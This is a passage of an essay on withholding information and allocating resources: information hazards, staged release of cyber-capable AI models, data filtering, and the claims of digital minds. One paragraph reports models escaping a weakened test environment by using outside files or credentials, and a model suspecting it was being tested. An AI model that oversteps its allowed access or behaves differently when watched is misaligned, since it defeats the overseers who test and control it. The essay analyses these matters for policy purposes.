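The village could instead pay the surveyor out of taxes and pin the survey to the wall for everyone to read, but the council would then have to judge which surveys were worth commissioning. Patents are a compromise in which inventors publish how their inventions work in return for a temporary monopoly. The need to reward people who produce information can justify charging for it or delaying its release, but it seldom justifies permanent secrecy, because there are other ways to pay them.

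Strategic advantage is a different reason to withhold information, since the holder doesn't want others to have it, however much they would pay. Suppose a village council wants a field for a reservoir and would pay up to 500,000. The owner would ask for the full amount if he knew this, but he doesn't, so he sells for 400,000.

The owner could object that the secret created nothing and only moved 100,000 from him to the villagers. The council could reply that he was hiding his lowest price too, and that neither side could bargain if only one had to be open. That reply is fair until the sale goes through, but afterwards the council should publish what it paid, so that people can check that it didn't, for example, pay the mayor's cousin twice what the field was worth. Secrecy between rivals can also affect everyone else. In the race models, it sometimes lowered the risk of disaster and sometimes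 raised it.

### Danger

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false rumours, although they can also do harm. Bostrom classes the genetic sequence of a lethal virus as a data hazard. An idea can be hazardous even without such detail. Drawing attention to something already public can also be hazardous, because it may show an attacker where to look.

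Suppose a laboratory discovers that a small change would make a mild virus deadly. Complete secrecy would keep the discovery from vaccine makers, who need to know about it, and an attacker might make the same discovery anyway. The laboratory could tell the vaccine makers and nobody else, but this works only if everyone who knows keeps the secret.

Now suppose 20 laboratories know about the virus, and publishing would do more harm than good. Each decides independently and has a 95% chance of judging correctly. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, even though none of them is malicious. The laboratory that worries least in effect decides for all of them, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

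Giving every laboratory a veto would cause the opposite problem. If publishing would do more good than harm, there is a 64% chance that at least one laboratory would wrongly block it. A majority vote would do better in both cases. If the laboratories' errors are independent, the chance that most of them are wrong is below one in a million. But a vote can't bind a laboratory that nobody has invited, and laboratories that read the same journals may all make the same mistake.

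### Two versions of one model

AI models make it harder to decide who should have access to which information because they can produce new information on request. A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software helps whoever asked, whether that person wants to fix the flaw or use it to break in.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a model called Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners, including large technology, security and financial firms. It later announced that it would add about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In June, it released the next model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards removed, and Anthropic offered it to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *Claude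 Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that when users asked Fable about cybersecurity or most topics in biology and chemistry, a less capable model answered instead.

OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that a group of testers would get the model's advanced cybersecurity features first. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the public version can review and repair code but refuses to write a working demonstration of an attack.

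The companies chose who got access, and they also wrote and applied the tests. OpenAI restricts a model in this way if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists identity checks, monitoring, limits on use and legal declarations for people who apply for the company's less restricted models. Such checks may keep out an anonymous criminal but are less likely to stop an approved employee who turns dishonest.

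The US government applied a cruder test in June, when it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic cut off all customers. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, reports that the government was concerned about a possible way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic described the bypass as narrow. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restored global access to Fable about two weeks later. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, again only to a set of US organisations, though it was working with the government to admit others. Nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model, since a test based on it excludes French hospitals while admitting American criminals. Such a test makes more sense as a way to preserve a national advantage.

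### Who gained and who was left exposed

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) justifies early access on the grounds that it gives defenders time to fix flaws before similar models become widely available. To test this reasoning, suppose anyone who gets a model needs 60 days to find and fix the flaws in their software. Under staged release, insiders get the model on day 0 and everyone else, including attackers, gets it on day 60. The table shows how long attackers can exploit flaws that nobody has fixed.

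| | Insiders | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the model on day 0 | 60 days | 60 days |
| Staged release | 0 days | 60 days |
| Staged release, but attackers get a similar model elsewhere on day 30 | 30 days | 90 days |

In the second row, insiders gain without outsiders losing anything. In the third, outsiders do worse than if everyone had received the model at once, because attackers have a month's head start on them. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports a similar complaint from security researchers, who say OpenAI's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers using freely downloadable models with the safeguards removed.

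The table leaves out that one person can benefit from a repair without leaving less for others. Mozilla has used successive versions of Mythos to find flaws in its Firefox browser, and everyone who uses Firefox benefits from the repairs. The people most exposed are those who depend on software that no insider maintains, such as a town whose floodgate runs on a program written by a now-retired contractor.

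Staged release also hinders some honest users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits would block some legitimate defensive work. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of the advanced security requests in OpenAI's own test. The completion rate was 2% for members of the lower of its two access tiers and 95% for members of the higher tier, who used a specialised model. The lower tier relaxes safeguards for more routine defensive work but made almost no difference to these requests.

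Some of the early restrictions were probably too broad. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards just as robust. If Anthropic is right, more than half of the earlier blocks did not improve safety.

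The companies gained as well. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. A company that sells to the people it decides to trust has a reason to favour large customers. This doesn't show that either company did so, and Anthropic set up a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software, which often has no large company behind it. But rejected applicants would have more reason to trust the decision if someone outside the company could review it.

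### What AI systems should be allowed to read

An assistant that books Nadia's eye appointment needs her calendar and the name of her clinic, but not her diagnosis or her letters. Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its job requires.

An assistant that knew more could help Nadia more. If it had read her letters, it might have avoided the day of her sister's wedding. Good's theorem doesn't show that she should let it read everything, because the theorem concerns the interests of the agent that learns, and Nadia's interests may differ from those of the assistant or the company that runs it. She can let the assistant read her letters if she thinks the help is worth it, but her sister, who wrote some of them, hasn't agreed to that.

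It also matters whether a system consults a record or trains on it. A company can end an assistant's access to a file when the job is done. But a model trained on the file may repeat parts of it to strangers, and removing one person's details from the model is difficult.

Preventing misuse can require reading private material. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on them for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. It promised to log every time an employee looked at the data. Business customers objected, and in September Anthropic announced a system that lets them keep the data on their own cloud storage and, by default, do any human review themselves. Privacy and safety conflict less if the company can detect misuse without holding everyone's conversations.

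Rules about what an AI may read also need enforcing, as the agent on the Medicare portal showed. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened closed environment, and a model could solve most of them only by getting out. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used outside files or credentials in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. This is a large improvement, but Mythos 5.2 also suspected more often than most earlier models that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in ordinary use.

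### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can also keep hazardous science out of a model's training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by removing text about dual-use biology, which could help with both medicine and weapons, and training language models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The models did about as well on general tests as models trained on unfiltered data, but did poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons.

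The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on the kind of text they had removed. The models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, about as much text as 2,000 long books. This resistance matters most for models that anyone can download, because their users can strip out a safeguard that only teaches a model to refuse. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) likewise cites work on language models in which undoing filtering took orders of magnitude more computation than undoing other safeguards.

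Filtering is less well tested for models that learn directly from biological data. Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The protein study notes that further training on those genomes can improve some of Evo 2's dangerous abilities, though nobody knows how well the model would have done without the filtering.

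A model trained without hazardous information can still use it when someone supplies it. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtered models could answer questions about the removed material when the relevant text was in the prompt. A model with a search engine could find that text itself, so its developer would also have to restrict what it can look up.

The main drawback of filtering training data is that it withholds knowledge from people with good reasons to ask. A vaccine researcher who passes every identity check can't get the missing knowledge from a filtered model, whereas Anthropic can give her Mythos with the biology safeguards relaxed. To serve both her and the public, a developer that relied on filtering might have to train a second model on the full data. It would then have to protect that model from theft, because a single leaked copy could give anyone the knowledge that was filtered out.

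## What share artificial minds could claim

When the village divided its 12 hours of processing, it counted only what people would gain. But some programs might one day have interests that matter morally. If so, they would need computing capacity as people need food, time and living space, because a program can't think or feel anything without a processor.

Nobody knows whether any AI system meets that condition. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that we don't know the criteria for consciousness even in living things, so developers will probably build vast numbers of AI systems without agreeing whether any of them can feel. Asking the systems won't help much, because a company that sells AI companions has a reason to make them act as if they had feelings, and a company that wants to keep owning its systems has a reason to train them to deny having any. Consciousness may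 also be the wrong test, since on some accounts a system with preferences could matter morally without feeling anything.

Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI, notes in *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that people have mostly discussed whether AI systems are conscious and how to keep them from suffering. They have said much less about whether AI systems should own property or vote. Forethought expects almost all future beings to be digital, so mistakes about their share could affect far more minds than mistakes about ours.

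### Getting more from each unit

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, call a being a super-beneficiary if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They describe nine ways a digital mind could become one, several of which need no exotic technology beyond the mind itself.

A digital mind would probably cost less to keep alive than a person, since it needs no housing, medicine or clean air. Computer chips switch millions of times as fast as nerve cells fire, so a digital mind with human abilities might also think thousands of times as fast as a person. At a thousand times human speed, it would live through almost three years in a day. Doubling its speed would take roughly twice the hardware, so even a single mind could use an enormous amount of computing capacity.

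Other ways depend on what well-being is. If it consists of pleasure, digital minds might have more of it, because boredom and habit wouldn't have to reduce it. Their pleasures might also be stronger, because a designer could ignore the evolutionary history that shaped ours. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, while no single meal matters nearly as much. If well-being consists of getting what one wants, a designer could give a mind wants that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. Many philosophers would refuse to count that wish, but a digital mind could also want friendship and knowledge, and get them in a virtual world using few resources.

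In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick used a similar being to argue against utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total well-being. His "utility monster" gains far more from any sacrifice than other people lose, so utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. One reply was that nobody could imagine a life millions of times as good as the best human life, but the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that people can easily imagine millions of lives.

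*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom treat these two cases as one. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual, but the first item on their list is the ability to reproduce quickly, which increases a population's total claim without increasing any one member's. A law that limits copying could keep a population small, but it would not reduce the claim of a single mind that gained a thousand times as much as a person from each hour of processing.

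### One person or 120 programs

Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy one person needs for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. It could then sustain 120 for a month. Suppose one person and 120 digital minds all depend on a small power station that supplies exactly that much energy each month, and that a month of life is worth the same to each of them.

| | The person | The 120 digital minds |
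|---|---|---|
| Greatest total benefit | Gets nothing | Run all month |
| Equal shares per mind | Gets enough for six hours | Pause for six hours a month |
| Priority to the worst off, if a pause does no harm | Lives all month | Wait in storage |
| Priority to the worst off, if a pause is as bad as death | Gets nothing | Run all month |

To maximize total benefit, the station would have to let the person die unless a month of life was worth more than 120 times as much to her as to each digital mind. Equal shares wouldn't save her either. Each share is slightly less than one digital mind needs, and a digital mind can make up the difference by pausing. The same share would keep the person alive for only six hours, and she can't pause until next month's delivery.

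Whom we should help under a rule of priority to the worst off depends on what storage does to a digital mind. If the mind can resume unharmed after 50 years, the person has far more to lose, so she comes first. If storage is as bad as death, someone suffers that loss whatever we choose, and the rule can only keep the number as low as possible. The digital minds might then have a stronger claim than she does. Shulman and Bostrom expect that owners might routinely delete old versions to make room for new ones, and a mind that could have lived for centuries but is due for deletion next week seems very badly off.

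None of this shows that anyone should create the 120 minds. On a strict "person-affecting" view, we should make people happy but need not create happy people, so we have no duty to create super-beneficiaries and may have a duty not to if they would harm people who already exist. Shulman and Bostrom reply that this strict view would also give us no reason to protect future generations from climate change. A weaker version that gives existing people extra weight avoids that result, but enough new minds could still outweigh them. The view also doesn't help once the minds exist, because they then have the same standing as anyone else.

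Rejecting utilitarianism doesn't remove the problem either. If the person owned the power station, many moral theories would allow her to keep it. But property rights don't settle who should receive public money, or who may use resources that nobody owns yet.

### When claimants can copy themselves

Equal shares work fairly well as long as the number of claimants stays fixed. Suppose a larger station supplies 12,000 units of energy a month to 50 people and 50 digital minds. A person needs 120 units a month and a digital mind needs one. An equal share is 120 units, so the people have just enough, and each digital mind can use its extra 119 units to run faster.

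Now one digital mind copies itself until there are 10,000 minds in total. If the copier and its copies doubled in number every day, this would take less than two weeks. Each share falls to 1.2 units, enough to keep a person alive for about seven hours a month, and the copier and its copies receive 99% of the energy. The copier needn't wish anyone harm. It might think, as many parents do, that more good lives make the world better. If everyone had a vote, its copies would also win every election and could change whatever rule the others had relied on.

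One remedy is to limit copying, either with a quota or by requiring anyone who makes a copy to post a bond that covers the copy's needs. Suppose the bond is ten years of energy, or 120 units. The copier can save 119 units a month from its share, so posting bonds for 9,900 copies would take it more than 800 years. Such a rule would violate people's freedom to have children if it were applied to them. Shulman and Bostrom answer that if people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, we would limit that too.

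Illegal copies are a harder problem. A copy has the same needs as any other mind and has broken no rule itself, so refusing it a share would punish it for what the copier did. But giving it a share would reward the copier.

Another remedy gives each lineage, meaning an original mind and all its copies, a single share. Shulman and Bostrom suggest something like this for voting, where anyone who copied themselves might have to share one vote with their copies. At the power station, the copier's whole lineage would get 120 units, so nobody else would lose anything. If all 9,901 members took turns, each could run for about four days a year.

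A family of ten should get more rations than a family of two, but exact copies of a mind could arguably share one allowance because, unlike children, they each remember deciding to make the copies. This argument fails when somebody else made the decision, as companies do with AI systems today. It would then be fairer to charge the company for the extra copies. Lineages would also be hard to define. If copies shared one allowance but newly trained minds each got their own, a company could claim more by training thousands of slightly different minds.

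### A portion for people

Neither remedy deals with a single mind that gets far more from each unit than a person does. Under equal shares, such a mind would be no threat to anyone, since it would just live better on the same allowance. But if the division followed need or benefit, it could still claim nearly everything. Shulman and Bostrom therefore consider reserving a portion for human beings:

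| | Score by total well-being | Score by ordinary human interests |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to people | Very low | 100% |
| Everything to super-beneficiaries | 100% | Very low |
| 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, 0.01% to people | About 99.99% | Perhaps 90% or more |

The high human score in the last row assumes an economy far larger than today's. A ten-thousandth of the Sun's output is about 200,000 times all the sunlight that reaches Earth. At the power station, a ten-thousandth would be 1.2 units a month, which wouldn't keep one person alive for a day. So the compromise would take little from the digital minds only after a huge expansion. Until then, people would have to reserve a much larger share, and the digital minds would have a better reason to complain.

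Artificial minds could call it prejudice to reserve a portion of resources for people. Shulman and Bostrom take this objection seriously and ask whether favouring people over digital minds with equal moral status would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They accept that two beings with the same abilities and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. In defence of a reserved portion, they point out that societies already protect minorities that are expensive to support, including the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. Countries also spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners.

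That second comparison is weaker. Many people think countries are wrong to do this, and if the excuse is that we owe more to members of our own community, an AI system that has worked in a town for years may have a better claim than a stranger overseas. It is also unclear who counts as human. If a person could copy her mind into a computer and keep her place in the reserve, the copying problem would recur there.

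People would also need a way to keep their share once digital minds greatly outnumbered them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that live well and want to uphold the arrangement. Engineering a child's values before birth would trouble many people, but Shulman and Bostrom reply that a programmer has to give a mind some preferences and might as well choose ones with good results. Their reply seems right about mild preferences, such as respect for existing property. It doesn't show that the arrangement is fair, because a developer could make a mind content with almost any share.

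The remedies work best together. Bonds and shares by lineage stop one party from multiplying to take everyone's share, and a reserved portion protects people from minds that are better at using resources.

### Resources beyond Earth

A larger supply would make all these conflicts milder, and nearly all of the supply is in space. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that spacecraft could eventually reach about 10 billion galaxies. Sending a one-kilogram probe towards each at 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun gives off in a minute. If a settled star system is easier to defend than to attack, the likely outcome is what Forethought calls "seizers keepers", where whoever arrives first could keep the system indefinitely.

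The argument for letting early claimants keep what they take is that somebody has to fund the journey. *Homesteading the Final Frontier*, from the American free-market think tank CEI, contends that companies struggle to raise money for space ventures because nobody can be sure of owning anything there. It suggests that the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which many people read as ruling out private property, may forbid only claims of national sovereignty. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* (2025) argues instead that the treaty makes space a commons, and that wealthy countries and corporations are trying to privatise it.

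John Locke argued that people may take unowned things if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. The first company to mine an asteroid would easily meet that condition, but a company whose self-copying probes claimed every star they reached would not, and it would leave nothing for most of the people and digital minds that will ever exist. Paying for the journey may entitle the company to a generous reward, but hardly to ownership of a galaxy.

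Existing institutions suggest other ways to divide resources. *Developing a Global Order for Space Resources* (2021), a law article, compares first-come, first-served international rules with allocation by an international authority, as under the law of the sea. In *Governing the Commons Beyond Earth*, Ternier leans towards the deep-sea mining model over one that would give states mining rights and is modelled on the body that coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits. But all these models divide resources among states, and an AI system has no state to represent it unless someone assigns it one.

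Forethought says it doesn't know whether an equal division should include digital people, or how much should remain as nature reserves. It therefore recommends delay. A new treaty could require international agreement before anyone claims resources outside the solar system, or restrictions could begin automatically once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* says that serious delay sometimes needs more international agreement than anyone can get, and describes deciding beforehand how to allocate property and settle disputes as more promising.

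Countries, like the farmers deciding whether to share their harvests, would find it easiest to agree before anyone knows who will be ahead. A country with a 20% chance of winning everything should usually prefer a guaranteed 20% share, but it would no longer have reason to prefer that after winning. Digital minds that don't exist yet can't bargain, so someone would have to reserve a portion for them without knowing how many there will be.

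There may be less time than the distances suggest. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (Forethought, 2026) reports that several large technology companies plan to run AI data centres in orbit, where solar panels get stronger and steadier sunlight. In *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk*, Tokos (2026) doubts that the companies can cool large data centres there, but still wants better rules for space now. Even small early projects could set precedents for large ones.

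Forethought would also make new rules expire unless governments renew them, perhaps after 20 years or after a set amount of computation. The computation limit would suit minds that live through centuries in 20 years. An expiry date works well for a ban, because everyone can still choose differently when it ends, but it works badly for a permit. If a probe leaves at 99% of the speed of light on the first day of a 20-year permit, it will be almost 20 light years away when the permit runs out, and an order to turn back would take centuries to reach it.
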